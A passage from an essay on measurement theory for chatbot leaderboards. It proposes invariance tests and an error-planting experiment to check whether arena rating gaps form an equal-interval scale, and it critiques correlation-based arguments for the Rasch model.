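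The simplest check is to estimate the gap between models A and B twice, once from their votes against stronger models and once from their votes against weaker ones, and compare the results. If A and B each have 3,000 votes against fairly evenly matched opponents in each group, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 13 points. The check would then detect a true difference of about 36 points 80% of the time. Arena votes already fail one version of this check, since the gap between the two Llama 3 models was wider head to head than against other opponents.

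Comparing groups of voters requires a slightly different check, because one group may be more decisive than another. Suppose one group's votes put A 40 points above B and B 80 points above C, while a more decisive group's votes give gaps of 60 and 120. The gaps differ but their ratio is the same, as it would be if the two groups used different units for the same scale. If the second group's gaps were 120 and 60 instead, no change of unit could make them match the first group's. The test should therefore check whether the ratio of gaps is the same in each group, which requires at least three models.

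Likewise, if every gap is wider on easy prompts than on hard ones by the same factor, only the unit has changed. If some gaps widen and others shrink, the two sets of prompts are measuring different mixtures of things. The differences between topics and languages in the previous section suggest that this happens, although noise in small groups of votes makes it hard to say how much. These tests need to account for the full uncertainty of each ratio, which can be large when the lower gap is close to zero.

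Passing an invariance test would make the ratings far more useful, but invariance alone wouldn't show that they measure a single trait, because ratings based on a fixed mixture of accuracy and style would also pass.

### Do the gaps follow anything measured independently?

Stronger evidence would connect rating gaps with a property we can measure without votes. The experiment with rotated bars did this for a physical dimension, since the log-odds of a correct choice rose in proportion to the known physical gap.

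*Thurstone-type Thresholds* makes an argument of this sort for the Rasch model. A linear equation predicted the difficulty of test questions very accurately from their features. The article concludes that the Rasch scale must have equal intervals, because otherwise a linear equation couldn't have explained so much of the variation.

The argument is better than an appeal to good fit, but a high correlation can't establish that much. A mildly curved version of a scale correlates almost perfectly with the original. For example, logistic and normal strengths are nearly proportional for win rates between 10% and 90%, so an equation that predicts one well will also predict the other well. The article would have to show that the equation fits the Rasch scale better than plausible alternatives and that it predicts the difficulty of new questions.

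Correlations between leaderboards are even weaker evidence. The correlation between the French arena's ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends only on the order of the models, so stretching the ratings at one end and squeezing them at the other would not change it.

Researchers could test the spacing more directly by planting factual errors in a known share of several models' answers, say 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and entering each version as a separate contestant. If errors reduce strength by fixed amounts, each extra 5% should lower the rating by the same number of points for strong and weak models, and against any opponent. A curved relationship would also be informative if it were the same for every model, because researchers could use it to convert points into errors. If each model needed its own curve, a gap in the ratings would not correspond to any particular amount of accuracy.
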